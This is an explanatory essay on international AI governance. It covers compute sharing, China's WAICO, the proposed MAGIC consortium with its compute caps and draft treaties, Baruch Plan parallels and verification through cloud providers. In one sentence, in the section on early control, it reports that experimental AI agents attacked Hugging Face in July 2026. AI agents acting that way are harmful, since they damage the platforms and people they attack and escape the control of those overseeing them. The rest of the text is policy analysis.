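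The country could also accept the technology and race in secret. If the leader handed over a model's weights and this raised the country's chance of winning from 10 to 30 percent, cheating would be worth 20 + 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 45, and the leader couldn't take the model back. If the leader instead ran the model on its own computers, it could end access as soon as it caught the country cheating. Assuming such access doesn't improve the country's chance of winning, cheating would add only 5 and put 20 at risk. The country would then have reason to keep its promise if its chance of getting caught were above 25 percent.

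Sharing seems to reduce racing only if the leader can withdraw what it shares and someone watches for secret training runs. Watching for them requires compute monitoring, which a research or access body would not do.

### Owning compute without policing it

All of these bodies would own compute or distribute it, but none could inspect or control anyone else's. The hypothetical company's training run needs 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43 million chip-hours. If the company applied to use LAION's facility, the managers could ask what it planned to train, require safety tests and refuse the application. But the company rents its chips from a cloud provider in country B, so it has no reason to apply. The facility could complete a run of the same size in 18 days if it used all its chips. If it then published the weights, anyone could obtain the resulting model, whereas the company would have a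 commercial reason to keep its own weights private.

The Safety Project would learn about the company's training run only if the company had agreed to share the model. It might then find a dangerous flaw before the model went on sale in country C, but the company could ignore the warning. The Collaborative could buy access for hospitals in country C and insist on safety tests in the contract. As a large customer, it would have some influence over the company, but too late to affect the training.

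Access to chips or models could matter more as the reward Ho and colleagues suggest for states that accept international rules. For example, a country might require its data centers to report large customers in return for access to a model it couldn't build. Some other body would have to check that the country complied.

### What Europe and others planned

European politicians adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" most readily, but mostly to describe industrial policy. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories". Each would have about 100,000 advanced chips, the number LAION had asked for. She compared this partnership of governments and companies to CERN because smaller firms and scientists could use it too. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building one.

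In November 2025 the Commission also started a pilot called RAISE, a virtual institute that brings together researchers, data and computing power at different sites, with €107 million in initial funding. Its structure resembles that of Stix's project, but its main purpose is to help scientists use AI. Neither plan is an AI Safety Project, since both are mainly meant to make Europe more competitive.

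Two smaller initiatives resemble the Collaborative more closely, though neither tries to offer the most advanced models. Switzerland and several partners started the International Computation and AI Network in 2024 to give researchers from poorer countries time on supercomputers. France and other partners launched Current AI in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million to fund open data and tools for public purposes. Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which Ho and colleagues thought might grow into an international safety project, became a national institute instead.

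### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded the largest new body for sharing AI, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South.

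Eight more countries joined within weeks, bringing the total to 37, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Sixteen of the members were in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not India. By November there were 38 members. No G7 or EU member had signed in July, which is one reason Western observers tended to dismiss the founding as a show, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Its columnist thought WAICO could influence how countries use AI even without formal authority.

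WAICO's mandate covers only civilian AI. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists its functions under the agreement:

- match countries that need AI with those that can supply it
- help members build the skills and institutions to use AI
- align AI strategies, rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source AI
- promote global governance of AI in line with the UN's work
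- cooperate with other international organizations

This puts WAICO closest to the Frontier AI Collaborative, with some standard-setting added. The list gives it no right to monitor compute or inspect data centers. Ho and colleagues wanted the Collaborative to be able to exclude states that might misuse AI, whereas WAICO is open to every state and sets no membership criteria, although its Council must approve each application.

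The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could pass a decision if everyone present voted. Members pay according to a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union. WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort WAICO's purposes. That condition will matter if AI companies fund an organization that helps countries choose their AI suppliers.

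The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that an organization with three members could make a decision with a single vote in favor, although under a two-thirds rule this would require another member to attend and abstain. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. At that time, China's foreign ministry still described WAICO as being set up. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree, so WAICO's legal status at the end of the month is uncertain.

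Members had already met in Beijing in November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* called the meeting WAICO's first summit, but it may have been closer to a preparatory meeting, since the organization was still being set up. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and said some members welcomed the idea. They also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, and criticized technological restrictions and the military use of AI.

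China may find it hard to supply much computing power, because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips. It can more easily share open models and training. Financial Express reported that, alongside WAICO, Xi promised developing countries a total of 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. China also plans centers to help groups such as the African Union use AI. SESEC, which follows Chinese standard-setting for European organizations, notes that most members have limited technology of their own and leaves open whether they will shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's.

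The United States is unlikely to join WAICO soon. It leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. India joined that group in February 2026. China's ambassador in Washington nevertheless invited the United States to join WAICO in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If the United States joined, WAICO would include the country with most of the world's AI chips, but it would still have no right to ask what anyone was training on them. If country B in the hypothetical case were a member, WAICO might help the company find B's data center, since matching supply with demand is one of WAICO's functions.

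## A single international consortium for AGI

In October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a joint research laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but OpenAI's charter uses the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

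Unlike the AI Safety Project, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would require its members to stop all other developers on their territory from building advanced AI, so it could not work without compute monitoring.

### The four properties

MAGIC would be exclusive, meaning that member states would forbid anyone else to train a model above a set amount of compute. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

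MAGIC would also be safety-focused. Its researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to rebuild the same abilities in designs that people can understand and keep within limits. They would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate design is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human ways of thinking. Miotti worked at Conjecture, the London company that was developing this approach, so he had a professional interest in the kind of research MAGIC would favor. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet that such designs are safer, and that none of them could compete with ordinary models that use more compute. This is a large part of their case for exclusivity, since a laboratory with no rivals could work more slowly.

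The third property is security. MAGIC's computers would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo lifestyle monitoring and risk prison if they leaked secrets. The site would be in a neutral place such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. That project largely hid its work from the American public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb in 1945 while working at Los Alamos.

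Finally, MAGIC would be collective. The United States and China might lead a first group of members, which would promise early on that any other country could join. Members would first share scientific results that cost almost nothing to copy, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They would later share income from general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing this income, and they don't explain how members would vote or who would appoint the director.

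### Earlier plans for a monopoly

*International AI Institutions* classes MAGIC with the Baruch Plan, which Hausenloy and colleagues don't mention, and with an earlier proposal by the researcher Daniel Dewey. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* (2015), Dewey asked what would happen if AI could become extremely capable within a short time. Even if one project learned to control such a system, others might be unable or unwilling to invest enough to do the same. He identified four kinds of strategy that might end this danger. One was international coordination, possibly through a joint project, modelled on the Baruch Plan, with a monopoly on hazardous AI development. Dewey conceded that this might be politically impossible.

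The Baruch Plan began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it in early 1946. They doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful nuclear plant from one secretly used for weapons, so they wanted the Atomic Development Authority to run the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

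Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on transparency and cooperation between Washington and Moscow, without immediate punishment for violators. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005), added automatic penalties that no state could veto. Within days, the Soviet Union responded with its own plan, which required the United States to destroy its bombs first. The Americans meant to keep them until the controls worked. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

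Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries' interests conflicted around the world, and by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had in the scheme.

People concerned about AI draw different lessons from this failure. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement of the kind the IAEA began in 1957. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group, so MAGIC's supporters are aware of this reluctance. Both lessons are uncertain because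 they rest on a single case. If the early Cold War would have prevented any agreement, the failure is only weak evidence against monopolies in particular.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that mostly make a monopoly harder. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop AI, that knowledge of it is widespread, and that nuclear programs are easier to verify. They add that a country gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A state that secretly broke MAGIC's ban could therefore keep gaining for years.

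### How states would enforce the ban

Hausenloy and colleagues describe enforcement briefly, partly in footnotes. It would have five parts:

1. Members agree on a limit for training runs. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Each member orders the cloud providers on its territory to prevent larger runs.
3. Members verify that the others are enforcing the limit, perhaps by inspecting hardware in data centers.
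4. Members build a directory of AI chips and watch the supply chain more closely.
5. Members refuse to export chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stay out or break the rules.

States could also set two compute thresholds for training runs. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", the national government would monitor a run closely and require reports and regular audits. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", it would prohibit the run by default. Neither threshold has a specified value, though the 10²⁴ FLOP limit serves the same purpose as the Horizon Threshold.

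The hypothetical cluster of 20,000 chips performs about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in practice. It would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 35 hours and use more than 60 times that amount over its 90-day run. If country B belonged to MAGIC, its cloud provider would have to refuse the job or stop it on the second day. If country B stayed out, members could withhold new chips but could do little about the 20,000 already there.

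To stay within the limit over 90 days, the company could use only about 320 chips, which would cost less than $10 million at roughly $30,000 each. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by compute policy researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough compute to train a state-of-the-art model. But many more could afford 320 chips, so enforcing this limit would mean monitoring many organizations besides the leading companies.

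### The limits in the two companion papers

Miotti and Akash Wasil, a policy researcher, developed the scheme in two more papers in autumn 2023, though the current copies name only Miotti. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) contains recommendations that the two originally wrote for the Bletchley summit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a complete draft treaty.

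| | MAGIC proposal | *Taking control* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban begins at | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervision begins at | No figure | No figure | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Who supervises | National governments | MAGIC, or regulators it certifies | National governments |
| Exception for MAGIC | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| Who revises the limits | MAGIC | MAGIC | A yearly conference, later an agency |

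The 10²¹ FLOP threshold is surprisingly low. The hypothetical cluster would pass it in about two minutes, and a single H100 could reach it in 29 days. The treaty would also require anyone who *uses* a model above this level to show that they follow safeguards, which would cover most people who use a chatbot at work. *Taking control* promises that most AI development would fall below its danger threshold and go on as usual, but that would be hard to achieve with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP.

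The treaty also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers mostly train large models on 16-bit or shorter numbers because this is faster. Under a literal reading, the hypothetical run might hardly count. The treaty bans the possession and use of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about 21 times that much, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw the model. The treaty makes no exception for MAGIC, so the country hosting the consortium would seem to break the treaty by letting it train a model above that limit.

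Negotiators could fix these drafting problems, but the order of events is a more serious concern. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states ratified it, while states would still be negotiating the agency to verify it and the rules for admitting foreign inspectors. Until they agreed on these, states would report their own large concentrations of chips and refer suspected violators to the UN Security Council. A state could leave on six months' notice, which is twice as long as the hypothetical run takes, so the other members would have at least some warning.

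The most practical idea in both papers is that governments should prepare to halt a training run or take a model offline at short notice, and test these arrangements regularly. This doesn't depend on a monopoly. In one suggested drill, officials would work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Without practice, a government would probably struggle to stop the hypothetical run in its first 35 hours.

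### What cloud providers know

Hausenloy and colleagues claim that members would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons and to enforce their terms of service. But the sources they cite are about what regulators could require data centers to disclose, not what providers already record.

A provider that charges by the hour knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. In the hypothetical case, it would bill for 43 million chip-hours. If the chips had run at full speed the whole time, they would have performed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the true total is 6 × 10²⁵. The bill gives an upper limit on the size of the run, but doesn't show whether the customer was training a model.

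This matters more at a low cap. At full speed, an H100 needs about 280,000 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A company using 1,000 of these chips to answer customers' questions would pass that total in 12 days without training anything. A provider would need to distinguish such companies from those training models, which is a version of the problem Shavit left unsolved.

A developer could also divide its work among several providers, none of which would see all of it. Some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centers, so they would be reporting on themselves. Cloud providers have useful records, but governments would need new rules to use those records for monitoring.

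### Whether early control requires a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a finished model is too late, because AI systems may improve rapidly during training. In their view, governments must intervene before training and be able to abort it if dangerous abilities appear. They conclude that stopping unchecked progress towards AGI requires a single central facility and a moratorium on everyone else.

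Later events support part of the argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental systems still being tested, so an audit shortly before release would have come too late. But the conclusion doesn't follow from the timing alone, because regulators can also require a license before training, as PauseAI and Trager and colleagues propose. *Taking control* itself would let companies train models between its two thresholds if they first convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

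The argument for a monopoly therefore needs another premise, possibly that nobody can yet provide convincing evidence of safety, as Miotti acknowledges. But that would be equally true of MAGIC's scientists, so it supports a moratorium for everyone, including MAGIC, until somebody can show that a system is safe.

Competition is a better reason to have a single laboratory. Licensed companies would still race each other up to the limit their regulators set, and each government would be under pressure not to hold back its own companies. A single laboratory would have no rivals as long as the ban held.

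Enforcement would also be simpler, for much the same reason Oppenheimer's group gave in 1946. Under a licensing system, an inspector in country B would have to check whether the company was training the model described in its license, but under MAGIC's ban the inspector would only have to show that the run had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. If Shavit's methods worked as intended, the inspector could do this without reading the company's code.

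However, nobody outside a monopoly could repeat its largest experiments and find its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace the single site, though this would be less secure. A monopoly may be easier to police than a licensing system, but it isn't the only way to act before training.

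### Compute as a measure of danger

Algorithmic progress steadily weakens a fixed compute cap, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

At the eight-month rate, efficiency improves about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends are equivalent to about a 13-fold increase in compute each year. A fixed cap would leave only the 2.8-fold efficiency gain, and perhaps less, because researchers need large experiments to discover some improvements. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would thus considerably slow the development of dangerous models outside MAGIC but wouldn't stop it.

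Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit over time. To hold developers to the ability that 10²⁴ FLOP could produce in October 2023, the limit three years later would have to be about 23 times lower, or 4.4 × 10²² FLOP. A company could reach that in 90 days with 14 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers. If the treaty's 10²¹ threshold fell at the same rate, one H100 would pass it in about 31 hours. The plausible correction after three years ranges from 6-fold to about 150-fold, so even a conscientious agency wouldn't know how far to lower the limit.

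Revising the compute threshold often would help a little. The draft treaty requires a review at least once a year, while Heim and Leonie Koessler thought revisions every couple of months might be appropriate, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold may become unworkable once advanced models are small and cheap.

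MAGIC's own research could bring that moment closer. Its scientists would try to reproduce existing abilities in smaller, more predictable systems. If their methods leaked, developers could use them to make the largest available models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose checking all results before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

Training compute also doesn't account for everything that makes a model powerful. Scholefield and colleagues note that people disagree about whether a threshold should include the compute used to improve a model after its main training run, or to operate it. The question has become more important as developers have built systems that do better when they take longer on each answer. If a cap covered only training, the company in the hypothetical case could still use its 20,000 chips to run a smaller model for longer.

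The alternatives to compute also have problems. A regulator can't easily quantify a model's design or the quality of its data. PauseAI's threshold includes abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's, but PauseAI admits that abilities are hard to predict. Compute is still probably the best way to choose which runs to examine, though it is less suitable as the sole test of what to forbid.

### Power, secrecy and membership

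Three months before the MAGIC proposal, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, objected to strict licensing and surveillance of AI in general. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that these controls would concentrate power and could undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. Howard preferred openness and wide consultation, so that society could learn to defend itself. According to *International AI Institutions*, he feared that central control would benefit already powerful AI companies and criminals willing to steal models.

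His concern about today's AI companies applies less to MAGIC than to licensing, because MAGIC would exclude those companies too. The concern about concentrated power applies more strongly. If MAGIC succeeded, whoever controlled its director would control a system nobody else could match. Without rules on voting, appointments or dismissal, the other members would have to trust that person. Supporters can reply that a few company executives already make such decisions with even less outside control, but that supports public oversight, which a single laboratory doesn't guarantee.

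Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the sole right to train models above 10²³ FLOP, which the hypothetical run passes in three and a half hours. The laboratory itself could not exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the run passes on its 37th day. This cap is a partial safeguard against the dangers of a monopoly, but someone would still have to inspect the laboratory.

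Secrecy makes shared control harder. MAGIC would need many member countries for its ban to cover as much of the world as possible, but every foreign scientist admitted to the laboratory could leak its work. Hausenloy and colleagues would solve this by letting all states join the moratorium but admitting only selected researchers to the most advanced work. A country with no researchers in that group would give up the right to train large models in return for a promise to share the benefits, and it could not see what the laboratory was building. The United States and China would presumably refuse such terms and each insist on having its own people inside.

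### The political feasibility

Hausenloy and colleagues say that they leave political feasibility aside, suggesting only that the United States and a few other countries might begin with national moratoria and turn these into a treaty. This raises a version of the 1946 problem. The country that stops first gives its rivals time to catch up, and a country that is behind may suspect that the ban is meant to keep it there.

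*Taking control* was more optimistic. It envisaged a second summit six months after Bletchley to consider the treaty, with most major AI powers signing within a year. The second summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, but its main result was voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Miotti rejects such commitments as inadequate because the companies themselves decide how much risk to take.

*Taking control* also cites polls in which 82 percent of Americans preferred to slow down AI development and 78 percent of British respondents, in a poll commissioned by ControlAI, supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. These answers show sympathy for regulation, but respondents gave up nothing by expressing it, and wanting to slow down AI development isn't the same as wanting to hand all advanced AI to one laboratory.

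According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the early nuclear debate showed that governments sometimes adopt proposals that would normally seem naive or extreme, but that their support can be cynical and short-lived. Governments in 1946 had also just seen two cities destroyed, and AI has produced no comparable warning.

### From a consortium to treaties without one

In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals made since 2023 for international agreements on AI safety. They recommended a treaty with a compute threshold and explicitly made no exemption for an international research institute. Under their treaty, a laboratory like MAGIC would face the same audits as a company.

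National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models above it at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that development paused. The hypothetical company could therefore start its training run but might have to stop partway. The proposal keeps the useful part of MAGIC's argument, control during training, without giving one consortium a monopoly. The treaty would apply to military as well as civilian AI and would need both the United States and China to take part.

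It also requires more of the monitors than a ban, which needs only an estimate of the size of a training run. The institutes would have to judge the model itself, and Scholefield and colleagues admit that tests can't yet show that a model is safe. They would require cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much compute each one uses, which suggests that they didn't think governments could rely on the providers' existing records. They consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to verify a treaty, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, and finally mechanisms built into chips.

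A TIME article argues for such a conditional treaty instead of an immediate pause. It says that many people consider a global pause politically unpalatable because the missing pieces of AGI may take a long time to arrive. Under a conditional treaty, governments would have to stop only when they see a specific danger. The weakness is that they must then agree quickly, in the middle of a competition, that the danger has arrived.

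Researchers still discuss the compute cap. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Miotti and Wasil's treaty alongside several proposals from 2025, including one for an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under that agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and forbids some AI research. The research ban addresses the efficiency problem more directly than repeated cuts to the threshold, because it tries to prevent the discoveries that make the threshold obsolete. But research needs little more than people and a few computers, so it would be much harder to monitor than a large data center, and policing it would intrude more on scientists.

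A halt of this kind would also deprive countries of beneficial uses of more capable AI, require the United States to give up its lead, and involve inspections that could expose secrets. Supporters accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse. Anyone who considers superintelligence unlikely will think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, so the treaty is hard to negotiate among governments that disagree about the risk.

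The Baruch Plan itself also has new advocates. Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which wants President Trump to co-lead a treaty between the United States and China. The coalition is trying to persuade about a dozen people who might influence him. By its own account, it includes 10 international non-governmental organizations and more than 40 expert advisers, but it is still at an early stage. Its treaty would depend on agreement between the two leading powers, which the original plan failed to achieve.

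Governments have so far used compute thresholds more cautiously than any of these drafts propose. The EU and South Korea use them to decide which models carry extra duties, not which models a company may train.
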